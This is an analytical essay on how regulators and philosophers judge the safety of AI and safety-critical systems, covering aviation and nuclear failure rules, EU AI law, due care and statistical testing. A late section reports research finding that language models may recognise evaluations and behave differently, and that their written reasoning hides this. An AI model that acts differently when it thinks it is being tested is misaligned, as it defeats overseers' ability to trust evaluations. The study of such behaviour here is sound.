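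Under the ban on single failures, engineers have to assume that any one part will fail during a flight, "regardless of its probability", and show that the result would not be catastrophic. Suppose one design depends on a valve that fails once in a trillion hours, and the aircraft crashes if it does. Another design has two independent pumps that each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft crashes only if both fail on the same one-hour flight. The chance of that is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰. Both designs are within the limit of 10⁻⁹, and the valve is 100 times less likely to cause a crash, but the FAA would normally accept only the pumps. It makes an exception for failures that any experienced engineer would agree won't happen, but manufacturers may not use probabilities to argue for an exception.

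Suppose an airliner used System A or System B to read one runway sign per flight hour, and any misreading would be catastrophic. System B would just meet the limit on probability, while System A's probability of failure would be 100,000 times the limit. But neither would be acceptable without a backup, because a single misreading would cause a catastrophe.

This comparison stretches the rule a little, because when either system misreads a sign, it is doing what its training led it to do rather than breaking down. The FAA distinguishes failures from errors, which include mistakes in design. Where software is too complex to test exhaustively, manufacturers can use what the FAA calls development assurance, a set of planned checks on the requirements, the design and the finished product. The checks are stricter when a malfunction would do more harm, but they don't produce a failure probability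 to compare with one in a billion.

### How many things have to go wrong

The ban on single failures resembles closeness because it depends on how many separate things would have to go wrong, not on how likely they are. Engineers use the word "cutset" for a set of failures that would together bring a system down. This gives another kind of distance:

distance in failures = the number of failures in the smallest cutset

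Like the distance to failure, this is a minimum. The valve design is at distance 1 and the pump design is at distance 2, the least the rule allows. Adding fifty more pairs of pumps, each pair essential, would make a crash about fifty times more likely but leave the distance at 2. Pritchard's two bombs differ in a similar way, since the racehorse bomb needs three upsets and the lottery bomb needs only one draw. But counting failures is cruder than his account of closeness, because the failure of a worn fuse counts as much as the failure of a solid steel shaft.

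If one pump has already failed without anyone noticing, the aircraft takes off one failure away from a crash instead of two. The FAA added limits for such hidden faults in 2024. Where two failures would be catastrophic and one could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must show that further protection is impractical. The probability that the hidden fault is present must be no more than one in 1,000, and the probability of catastrophe with it present must be no more than about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.

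That last figure limits how often an aircraft may be close to catastrophe, so regulators sometimes limit the probability of being near a failure as well as the probability of failing. The share of ordinary photographs with a failure within 3 per cent is a similar quantity, and for System B it is nearly 1. The comparison doesn't show that System B is unacceptable, because a broken pump differs greatly from a slight change in brightness.

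The FAA also handles some failures by assuming that they will happen, because it doesn't think anyone can estimate how likely they are. It therefore exempts jammed flight controls from the one-in-a-billion limit. Instead, the manufacturer has to show that the aircraft could still fly and land with the controls jammed, and that the chance of a further failure preventing this is no more than one in 1,000.

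A defender of probability can explain the ban on single failures in much the same way. If a fleet flies a million hours a year, each pump will fail about ten times a year, so engineers can check their estimate against the records. The valve would fail about once in a million years, so they have to rely on theory for its failure rate. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the theory is wrong and the valve really fails once in 100,000 hours, the overall probability of a crash is about 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the limit. The FAA warns that data on failure rates are usually imprecise, and that calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a failure is extremely improbable. So the ban is good evidence that regulators want more than a low calculated probability, but it doesn't show that they think of risk as closeness.

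### A second safety system

Pritchard argues for closeness using the example of a nuclear power station. Its safety system may be very unlikely to fail, but if it has no backup, he thinks a disaster is an easy possibility, like a lottery win. A backup system that starts when the first one fails makes a disaster less likely and "modally further out", because more would have to go wrong. He adds that operators should look for facts that could mean a disaster is closer than they think, such as the effect of extreme weather on the safety systems.

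American nuclear rules have long included a requirement of this kind, the single-failure criterion. A reactor meets it if it can still perform its safety function when any single component fails, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule*. The regulations, as reproduced on CustomsMobile, count several failures resulting from one occurrence as a single failure.

Developers of new reactors can now use Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), instead of the older rules. Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. The law firm Perkins Coie says the main change is that applicants carry out a probabilistic risk assessment, another systematic evaluation of risk, or a combination of the two, instead of relying on fixed assumptions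 such as a single failure. A probabilistic risk assessment is a calculation of how often accidents would happen, based on how often each thing goes wrong.

American nuclear regulation has moved towards using probability, but Part 53 still requires defence in depth, which means several layers of protection, so that a disaster would have to get past more than one barrier. The NRC says the new rules give designers more flexibility while continuing to ensure safety.

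### Barriers that fail together

Two barriers are better than one only if the same event can't defeat both. The NRC's *Item C-13* describes several ways one cause can disable both: identical parts may fail together in the same conditions, the control system and the protection system may share a sensor, or one failure may set off a chain of others. The single-failure criterion can't predict the consequences or probabilities of such failures.

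Probabilistic assessments can miss common-cause failures too. According to the NRC's *Issue 172*, they generally don't include those caused by human error in manufacturing or installing the parts. An engineer who multiplies two small probabilities can therefore overlook a shared cause, just as one who counts two barriers can.

The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Failures can share a cause such as a loss of power, a fluid leak, a faulty sensor that feeds several systems, or a design mistake. Under this rule, three copies of System B that receive the same photograph count as one barrier, because a photograph that makes one copy fail will make them all fail.

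Using different software helps, but perhaps less than it seems. Suppose one photograph in 1,000 shows a snow-covered sign, and System A misreads a tenth of these and no others. Its failure probability is then one in 10,000, as before. Engineers add a second sign reader, built by another company, that has exactly the same record, and the car gets the speed limit wrong only if both misread the sign. If their failures were completely independent, this would happen once in 100 million uses:

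1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

But both readers have trouble with snow. Even if snow is the only thing their failures have in common, they will both misread one snow-covered sign in 100:

1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100,000

The pair will fail 1,000 times as often as the engineers expected. A stored map of speed limits would be a better backup. It may be wrong more often than the second reader, for instance at roadworks, but snow doesn't affect it.

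System B would benefit from a different kind of backup, such as a second camera a metre from the first, with software that accepts a reading only if both photographs give the same answer. Camera noise would then have to produce a misleading pattern in both photographs at once. The distance in failures rises from 1 to 2, although each photograph is still within 3 per cent of one that the software would misread. A developer can therefore add barriers without increasing the distance between ordinary inputs and failing ones. The extra camera gives less protection against an adversary, who may be able to alter both photographs. The FAA's guidance excludes sabotage from the external events it covers.

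Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, recommend several layers of protection for self-driving cars. The main system might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. An emergency braking system with a simple radar would stop the car sharply just before it reached the object. Between these, they suggest a safety system that uses a simpler model of the road and would change lanes early as a precaution. They argue that the main and safety systems can reasonably be expected to fail somewhat independently because their designs differ. They concede that such variety generally makes systems more reliable, but that it is hard to show that it helps in a particular case or to measure how much. This is a serious problem for certification, because regulators have to decide particular cases.

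### European rules for AI

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The definition has applied since February 2025. Under it, System A carries 100,000 times the risk of System B.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job, to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness includes resilience to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, and the article lists backups as one way to achieve it. Cybersecurity includes, where appropriate, protecting the system against inputs an adversary has designed to make it fail. The article sets neither a maximum failure probability nor a minimum distance to failure. It was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission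 proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest.

Article 15 affects cars and aircraft only indirectly, through their own safety laws. If it applied directly to a sign reader, the robustness duty would count against System A, which fails in snow, and the cybersecurity duty would count against System B, whose failures are easy to trigger for anyone who knows where to look.

The cybersecurity duty doesn't conflict with the definition of risk in Article 3, because adversaries make close failures more probable. Nobody can say by how much, but a regulator can require protection without waiting for an estimate, as the FAA does with jammed controls.

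The Act also covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Its duties for their providers took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how providers can comply. For the most advanced models, a provider that signs the code estimates the probability and severity of harm. It also defines levels of risk, mainly by a model's capabilities, and leaves a safety margin below the unacceptable level. The margin allows for uncertainty, for instance because tests may miss some capabilities or someone may get round the model's safeguards.

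This margin is a distance in capability, not between inputs. Suppose a provider considers a model too dangerous to release if it scores 60 per cent on a test of hacking skills, and sets a margin of 10 points. A model that scores 52 per cent needs stronger safeguards, although it is still below the danger level. The score shows how much more capable the model would have to be to reach that level, but not whether its failures are rare or how small a change to a prompt would cause one. Two language models with the strengths and weaknesses of System A and System B could get the same score.

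The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closer to measuring the distance between inputs. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which a component will operate, collect data that represent those conditions, and check that small changes to the input don't cause large changes in the output. In November 2025, it published its first regulatory proposal on AI in aviation, which builds on several years of draft guidance.

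System A could meet such requirements if its developer excluded snow-covered signs from the operating conditions and the car could detect when it had left those conditions. System B would have trouble passing the check on small changes. But Hornischer's theorem means that nobody can demand a fixed margin around every realistic photograph.

### A bus whose brakes fail in rare weather

A company can meet a limit on probability and still seem careless. Helmreich and Pritchard (2021), in *Against the Odds*, discuss due care, the care that a reasonably careful person would take to avoid injuring others. American courts often assess it with a formula from a 1947 case. The defendant has taken due care if:

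cost of preventing the harm > probability of the harm × size of the harm

In their main example, a bus company uses brakes that work well but fail completely when temperature, air pressure and humidity combine in a very unusual way. This happens on at most one ride in 10,000, but the company runs so many buses that it can expect at least one accident every two years. Safer brakes would cut its profits almost in half. Suppose they would cost £5 million a year and each accident does £4 million of harm. With one accident every two years, the expected harm is £2 million a year, so the formula doesn't require the company to replace the brakes.

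Helmreich and Pritchard then add details to the case in two ways. In one version, the company also owns a car service and keeps the dangerous buses running because accidents lead passengers to switch to its cars. In the other, the company's researchers think they have found a way to replace the brakes at no cost, but the board won't listen to them. Neither company is taking care, although the probability of an accident is the same as before.

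These two cases don't settle much. Listening to its researchers would cost the second board almost nothing, so its refusal would be at fault under the formula. The first company wants people to get hurt, and the law can forbid that separately. Measuring risk by closeness wouldn't solve the problem either, since a company could install an excellent safety system and still hope that it breaks.

A more persuasive example is a drowsy train driver who works out that he will injure fewer people if he takes a ten-minute nap on the emptiest stretch of track. If the train hits someone while he is asleep, he is negligent even if his calculation was right. Helmreich and Pritchard conclude that due care requires some effort to avoid harming each person, not only a low total number of injuries. They also cite a 1962 case in which a ship's captain learned that a crewman was missing, probably overboard,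 and sailed on because there was no realistic hope of rescue. The court held that he should have stopped and searched anyway.

A large company can't expect to avoid all accidents, but Helmreich and Pritchard argue that it can still take due care by making each accident a remote possibility. Suppose the bus company can afford one of two improvements, which cost the same and would prevent the same number of accidents. It could buy brakes that fail in only half of the dangerous weather conditions, or install a system that detects those conditions and stops the bus safely. The wrong weather would still be enough to cause an accident with the new brakes, whereas an accident with the warning system would also require a fault in the system, and people would ask what had gone wrong. On their view, only the warning system lowers the risk.

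The guidance for airliners supports part of this argument. Manufacturers should usually assume that an aircraft will meet the conditions it is designed for, such as landing in thick fog, and not count the rarity of those conditions in its favour. The FAA does accept set probabilities for some kinds of weather, and it doesn't require manufacturers to combine a single failure with extremely remote conditions. But conditions that affect one bus ride in 10,000 are much more common than that. If a similar rule applied to buses, a company that ran them in all weathers couldn't defend its brakes by saying that the dangerous combination is rare.

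System A, in the example with two sign readers, is like the bus. If the manufacturer sells the car for use in snow, an assessor who followed the airliner guidance would assume the sign is covered in snow. System A's failure probability would then be one in ten instead of one in 10,000. The remedy is also similar, because the car could detect snow and hand the decision to the driver.

System B is more like another of Helmreich and Pritchard's examples, a snack that kills the one person in a million who has a certain undetectable gene. Just as the snack can kill someone without anything unusual happening, System B can misread a sign without anything breaking, if the noise in the camera falls into an unlucky pattern. There is no warning like snow to look out for, so the car would need a backup that doesn't depend on the photograph.

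Helmreich and Pritchard bring their account closer to probability by saying that a type of accident is no longer remote once it happens at a regular, predictable rate, even if nobody knows the cause. The company then has to revise its precautions. But if an operator is large enough, almost any type of failure will happen at a predictable rate. At a billion uses a day, System B would fail about once a day. Its failures would stop being remote because more people were using it, although nothing about any single use had changed.

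They also accept that a company may sell a painkiller that will kill a tiny, predictable share of its users, if the benefit to everyone else is great enough. They regard this as a case where morality permits harming a few people to help many more, not as taking care to avoid harm. To tell whether a product is like the painkiller or like the snack, a regulator has to know how many people it will kill and how much good it will do, and closeness measures neither.

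### Adding, weighing and checking

Probabilities of harm can be combined into an expected total. Suppose an aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures, each at the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. If 1,000 aircraft of this type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they will fly 90 million hours, and we should expect about nine catastrophes. The limits would allow that much harm, though the FAA doesn't intend its figures as forecasts of accidents. The distance in failures gives no such total, because it is 2 whether an aircraft has one fatal combination of two failures or 100.

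A regulator can also compare the benefit of lowering a probability with the cost of doing so. If safer brakes cost the bus company only £1 million a year, the formula would require it to fit them, because they would prevent £2 million of harm. Nobody has proposed a similar monetary value for making an accident depend on three failures instead of two, and it is hard to see how anyone could set one without estimating how many accidents this would prevent.

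Regulators can check probabilities against what happens, but a claim of one failure in a billion needs far more evidence than a developer can usually collect before a product goes on sale. The FAA has kept the Concorde figures because aircraft designed to meet both them and the ban on single failures have had an acceptable safety record. If experience shows that a failure can happen, the FAA does not accept a calculated probability below one in a billion as sufficient.

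Near misses are also evidence of how close a failure came. In *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, Dietterich (2025) recommends counting them because they can reveal new kinds of failure before anyone gets hurt. But some are hard to recognise. Suppose a self-driving car has to stay at least two metres from pedestrians, and a woman jumps out of its way just in time. The car's records show that it kept its distance, so recognising the near miss requires working out what would have happened if she had stayed where she was.

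Near misses are most useful when they are unusual. If System A has low confidence in its readings of several signs in light snow, its developer learns that heavy snow may be a problem. But if a near miss is any photograph within 3 per cent of one that the software would misread, System B has one at almost every sign, so its near misses don't help the developer predict which sign it will misread next.

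## Whether a passed evaluation gives knowledge that a system is safe

An assessor who has watched software pass billions of tests without a failure has excellent evidence that it rarely fails, but whether she knows this depends on how easily worse software could have passed the same tests.

### The next use and the failure probability

Suppose a sign reader fails once in 100 billion uses, and its assessor believes that its failure probability is below one in a billion. As with System B, this belief can be safe even if her belief that it will read the next sign correctly is unsafe. Similarly, someone can know that a die is fair without knowing that the next throw won't be a six.

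But a belief about a failure probability can be unsafe too. If the true figure were 0.99 in a billion, a slightly snowier winter might have pushed it over the limit of one in a billion. If it were one in 100 billion, it would have stayed well below the limit. The belief may also be unsafe because of how the assessor formed it. If she relied on a test, she has to ask whether the software could easily have passed even if its failure probability were too high.

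### What a run without failures supports

Suppose the software takes n independent tests drawn from the deployment distribution, and the assessor can always tell whether an answer is right. If the failure probability is p, then:

chance of no failures in n tests = (1 − p)ⁿ

The assessor doesn't know p, but she can work out which values would make a run without failures surprising. The usual cut-off for "surprising" is a chance of 5 per cent. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n × p is about 3. Therefore:

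upper limit on the failure probability, at 95 per cent confidence ≈ 3 ÷ n

Drug regulators rely on the same rule, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If 3,000 patients take a new drug and none has a stroke, the upper limit for the risk of stroke is one in 1,000. Higher confidence takes more tests. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of software that handles 4,602 demands without failing, which supports a limit of one in 1,000 at 99 per cent confidence.

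Establishing a limit of one in a billion therefore takes three billion tests. The table shows how likely different sign readers are to pass all of them.

| Failure probability | Chance of passing three billion tests |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 billion | 97% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 74% |
| 1 in a billion | 5% |
| 2 in a billion | 0.25% |
| 10 in a billion | about 1 in 10 trillion |

A sign reader that only just meets the limit, with a failure probability of 0.9 in a billion, would fail the test 93 per cent of the time. This matters for another theory of knowledge, proposed by the philosopher Robert Nozick. On his theory, a person knows something only if she would believe it if it were true and wouldn't believe it if it were false. *Tracking and Statistical Knowledge* points out that statisticians design tests to avoid both kinds of mistake, so the theory seems to suit them well. But close to the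 limit, three billion tests avoid passing software that exceeds it only by failing most software that meets it.

The 95 per cent describes the procedure, which passes software at or above the limit no more than 5 per cent of the time. As Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, this kind of guarantee holds only before anyone draws the sample, since the sample may turn out to be unrepresentative. Software that has passed doesn't necessarily have a 95 per cent chance of being under the limit, because that chance also depends on how good the software was likely to be before the test.

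Three billion tests can take a very long time. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Engineers running one copy in real time would wait more than a million years on average for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Sign readers are easier to test, because 10,000 cars that each photographed a new sign every ten seconds would collect three billion photographs in five weeks. But someone also has to determine what each sign really says, and a person who spent five seconds on each photograph would need about 475 years without a break.

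The photographs also have to be independent. If they were all taken on a few sunny afternoons, it would be unsurprising for a network that read the first thousand correctly to read the rest correctly too. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that an assessor who can't rule out correlation between tests may gain little confidence from a longer run of successes. The exception is software that might have no faults, because each success then makes it more likely that there are none. Having no faults may be a reasonable hope for a short program that checks a temperature, but hardly for a network that reads photographs.

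### The lottery problem one level up

Suppose the sign reader that fails once in 100 billion uses passes all three billion tests, and the assessor correctly concludes that its failure probability is below one in a billion. With a slightly different set of training photographs, the developer might have delivered a version that fails twice in a billion uses. That version would fail six of the tests on average, but it has a 0.25 per cent chance of failing none. In a world where it fails none, the assessor uses the same method and wrongly reaches the same conclusion.

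Whether that world is close depends partly on whether the developer came near to delivering the worse version, and partly on whether a lucky pass is a close possibility. The second question raises the lottery problem again. Suzy couldn't know from the odds alone that her ticket had lost, although it had only one chance in 14 million of winning. The worse version has one chance in 400 of passing. If a lottery win is always close, so is a lucky pass. The strict safety condition allows no error in any close world, so it would then imply that the assessor doesn't know.

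If lucky passes are always close, testing can never turn an unsafe belief into a safe one. If the developer could easily have delivered a worse version, running 30 billion tests would cut that version's chance of passing to about one in 10²⁶, but the assessor's belief would still be unsafe, just as a bigger lottery didn't help Suzy. If the developer could not easily have delivered a worse version, the assessor's belief was already safe after ten tests.

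Goodman and Salow describe a bag that contains a fair coin and a coin with two heads. Someone draws one without looking and flips it 100 times, and it lands heads every time. They argue that if anyone can ever learn a general regularity from experience, this person can learn that the coin has two heads. Yet she could easily have drawn the fair coin, and it could have landed the same way. A philosopher who counts every sequence a fair coin could produce as a close possibility has to deny that she knows the coin has two heads, which is hard to accept.

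A defender of strict safety can reply that some lucky passes need much more luck than others. About six of the three billion photographs would have to be different for the version that fails twice in a billion uses to pass, compared with about 3,000 for a version that fails once in a million uses. If closeness depends on how many separate things would have to change, the first pass may be close while the second is remote. The assessor then doesn't know that the failure probability is below one in a billion, but she may well know that it is below one in a million.

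Engineers sometimes reason in a similar way. Bishop and colleagues discuss an assessor who is 99 per cent confident that a failure probability is below one in 100,000 and therefore treats it as certain that it is below one in 1,000. They show that this can be a mistake. Write y for the limit and x for the assessor's doubt that the software meets it. In the worst case, all of that doubt concerns software that fails every time, which gives:

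greatest possible chance that the next use fails = x + y − xy

If x is 0.01 and y is 0.00001, this is about one in 100, which is ten times the supposedly cautious figure. An assessor who is 95 per cent sure that the chance of failure per use is at most one in a billion, and can say nothing else, can't rule out a 5 per cent chance that the next use will fail. A long run of successes greatly reduces the chance that can't be ruled out, because it shows that the software doesn't always fail.

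The tolerant version of the safety condition, which allows errors in a small share of close worlds, is easier for the assessor to meet, but it makes her knowledge depend on which versions the developer could easily have delivered. Suppose half of those versions are good and fail once in 100 billion uses, while the other half fail twice in a billion, which is over the limit. Only about one in 400 of the versions that would pass is over the limit, so if she passed a good one, she knows that it is under the limit. Now suppose that only one version in 1,000 is good. Then 72 per cent of the versions that would pass are over the limit, and she doesn't know, even if she happened to test a good one. This seems right, since a good result deserves more suspicion when the developer is careless.

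The same problem arose for the translation service. If a regulator issues 1,000 certificates to developers of the better kind, she can know, for each correct certificate, that it is correct, yet there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one is wrong. Grote and colleagues call work that connects such conditions with machine learning promising, but question how compatible the conditions are with good statistical practice.

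### When a pass needs no luck

More tests make lucky passes rarer, but software can also pass wrongly without any luck, and then extra tests achieve nothing.

A language model may have seen the test questions during training, in which case its score partly reflects memory. Developers can also spoil a test by using it repeatedly, even if they never train on the questions. Suppose a developer builds 400 versions of a sign reader, each of which fails twice in a billion uses, and tests them all on three billion photographs. There is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will pass without an error. For this reason, Grote and colleagues say that developers can use a set of test data only once, and must never use it to choose between models. They also ask whether anyone can still find unseen questions for a model whose training data may include the whole internet.

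The test may also differ from real use. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six leading models four safety tests, first directly and then through the kind of software that companies build around models. One arrangement, which splits a task among several copies of a model and combines their answers, lowered measured safety by an average of 7.3 percentage points. On a test of whether models flatter users by agreeing with them, the same arrangement lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so an assessor who knew only the direct scores could not have predicted whether a model's score would rise or fall.

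Replacing multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones also changed scores by about 5 to 20 points, although Gringras attributes this to how researchers measure safety, not to the models' underlying safety. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compares five other tests and likewise concludes that a score depends on the testing procedure as well as the model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that developers may never have tested a safeguard with the permissions and components that the finished product has.

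The third problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers could use the internal activity of each of six models to tell, with better than chance accuracy, whether a prompt came from a test or from ordinary use. This doesn't show that the models act on the difference. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which recognising a test changed a model's behaviour, and one in which it had at most a small effect on the answers.

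Assessors can't rely on a model's written reasoning to show whether it has recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues report that a newer Claude model was much better than its predecessor at identifying tests when asked afterwards, but mentioned them unprompted much less often. They then trained a model to mark its answers whenever it recognised a test, but none of the three families of methods they tried reliably detected that recognition from the model's internal activity.

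In all these cases, the assessor could run three billion tests and learn almost nothing about real use. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the model would pass however likely it is to fail in use. A pass can't reduce that chance and may increase it, because a model that is bound to pass is at least as likely to pass as any other.

The 3/n rule gives the same limit to two assessors with the same results, even if one used questions that had been online for years and the other wrote new ones and kept them secret. The first assessor's belief could much more easily have been false. A defender of probability can accept this and say that the first assessor should be less confident. Bishop and colleagues agree that doubts about a test's assumptions should lower confidence in its result, but warn that these doubts are harder to quantify than doubts about the number of tests. Asking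 how a pass could easily have been wrong helps an assessor find such doubts, but not quantify them.

### What trust requires

Philosophers disagree about what a good record entitles people to believe. Vandenburgh argues that software is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. Accuracy is not enough, because software can easily achieve it without any real connection to the truth. For example, if 2 per cent of patients have a disease, software that calls everyone healthy is right 98 per cent of the time.

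Vandenburgh compares relying on accuracy alone with an imaginary court case. A bus has caused a crash, and the only evidence against the Blue Bus company is that it runs 80 per cent of the city's buses. Most people would refuse to hold the company liable. A common explanation is that the court doesn't know whose bus it was, and that we need knowledge before we may stop investigating or act. Vandenburgh thinks we also need knowledge before we may accept software's outputs without further checks.

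Durán and Formanek require less. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that people are justified in trusting a model's outputs if it reliably produces correct ones. As Grote and colleagues describe it, the evidence for reliability comes from four sources: formal checks and test results, stable performance in varied conditions, a history of successful use, and expert judgement. A passed evaluation is only part of this evidence, so computational reliabilists can also object to a certificate that rests on a single test. Grote and colleagues see two weaknesses. Nobody has a good mathematical theory of why modern networks work on new data, and a history of use and expert judgement are valuable only in a field with settled standards, which the arrival of AI may disrupt.

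Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, accept that reliability matters but deny that counting errors is enough. They imagine an oncologist who is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and an AI system that is right in 990. The two disagree about whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy. If only the counts matter, the AI system's answer is better justified. Rathkopf and Heinrichs reply that people know roughly what kinds of mistake an oncologist makes, whereas AI systems can make strange errors. An error is strange if a change that people wouldn't notice or would think irrelevant causes an answer that they would find wildly wrong.

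The philosopher Paul Humphreys gives the example of Roger, who is excellent at recognising pictures of cubes but once in a while calls a cube a hippopotamus. Humphreys thinks such a mistake, however rare, should make us doubt that Roger's other beliefs about cubes are well justified.

The oncologist example is weaker than it looks. If the oncologist and the AI system make mistakes independently, the system will be right in 84 per cent of their disagreements, so a patient who knew nothing else should follow it. Rathkopf and Heinrichs also concede that a yes-or-no answer may leave no room for a wild mistake. Their argument is stronger when software has hundreds of possible answers, because counting errors treats a near miss and a wild mistake as equal.

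Vandenburgh replies in a footnote that strange errors aren't unique to AI. Mistaking a papier-mâché front for a barn would seem strange to someone who thought about what the two are made of, and what matters is how likely people are to encounter such errors. This reply is persuasive when an assessor can measure that likelihood in the conditions of use. It is less persuasive when conditions change, because an assessor can guess how snow will affect a human driver but may have no idea what will cause a strange error in an AI system.

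Humphreys suggests using only models whose errors never exceed a fixed degree of strangeness. Rathkopf and Heinrichs answer that nobody could be certain a model met this condition, because tests cover only a limited sample of inputs. A model could therefore pass every test and still exceed the limit, which is also a problem for limits on the probability of failure. Humphreys's rule might also exclude accurate models in favour of less accurate ones with more familiar mistakes.

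### Knowledge or a well-supported probability

The Blue Bus case gives a regulator less reason to demand knowledge than it seems to. Vandenburgh explains the case by arguing that the number of buses a company runs doesn't bear directly on who caused the crash. Test results, however, do bear directly on how likely a system is to fail. The case therefore counts against claiming to know that a particular diagnosis is right merely because the software is usually right, but not against a certificate that only states how often the software fails.

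A regulator who waits until she knows that a system is safe may also do harm. Suppose the sign readers now in use make 100 mistakes a day. The regulator is 95 per cent sure that a replacement would make 10 and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that it would make 200. She doesn't know that the replacement is better, but its expected number of mistakes is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 200 = 19.5 a day, about 80 fewer than the current readers make. The case for approval is stronger if she can withdraw the certificate when the replacement makes too many mistakes.

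A well-supported probability is therefore enough for a decision of this kind, but the test results alone cannot support it. If the regulator's 5 per cent left out the chance that the developer had trained the software on the test photographs, she could not rely on her calculation. She needs good evidence that the photographs were new, that they resembled real use and that someone checked the answers properly, though she may not need to know that the failure probability is low.

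She can also ask for a claim that the evidence can support. In *A brief update on inevitable doubt*, Strigini (2025) recalls the reliability researcher Bev Littlewood asking in the 1980s how Airbus had turned its requirement of one catastrophic failure in a billion flights into a claimed fact. Strigini advises making the claim more modest and looking for the evidence it needs.

British regulators did this in the early 1990s for the nuclear reactor Sizewell B. According to Bishop and colleagues, the software that would shut the reactor down was originally supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence was strong enough. The reactor also had a simpler backup system that didn't use software. A review found that the plant would be safe enough if the software failed no more than once in 1,000 demands, partly because engineers could make a stronger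 reliability claim for the backup. The regulators accepted this weaker requirement, and extensive testing after they licensed the reactor supported it with high confidence. But nobody had said how confident the regulators were when they approved the software, or how confident they needed to be.
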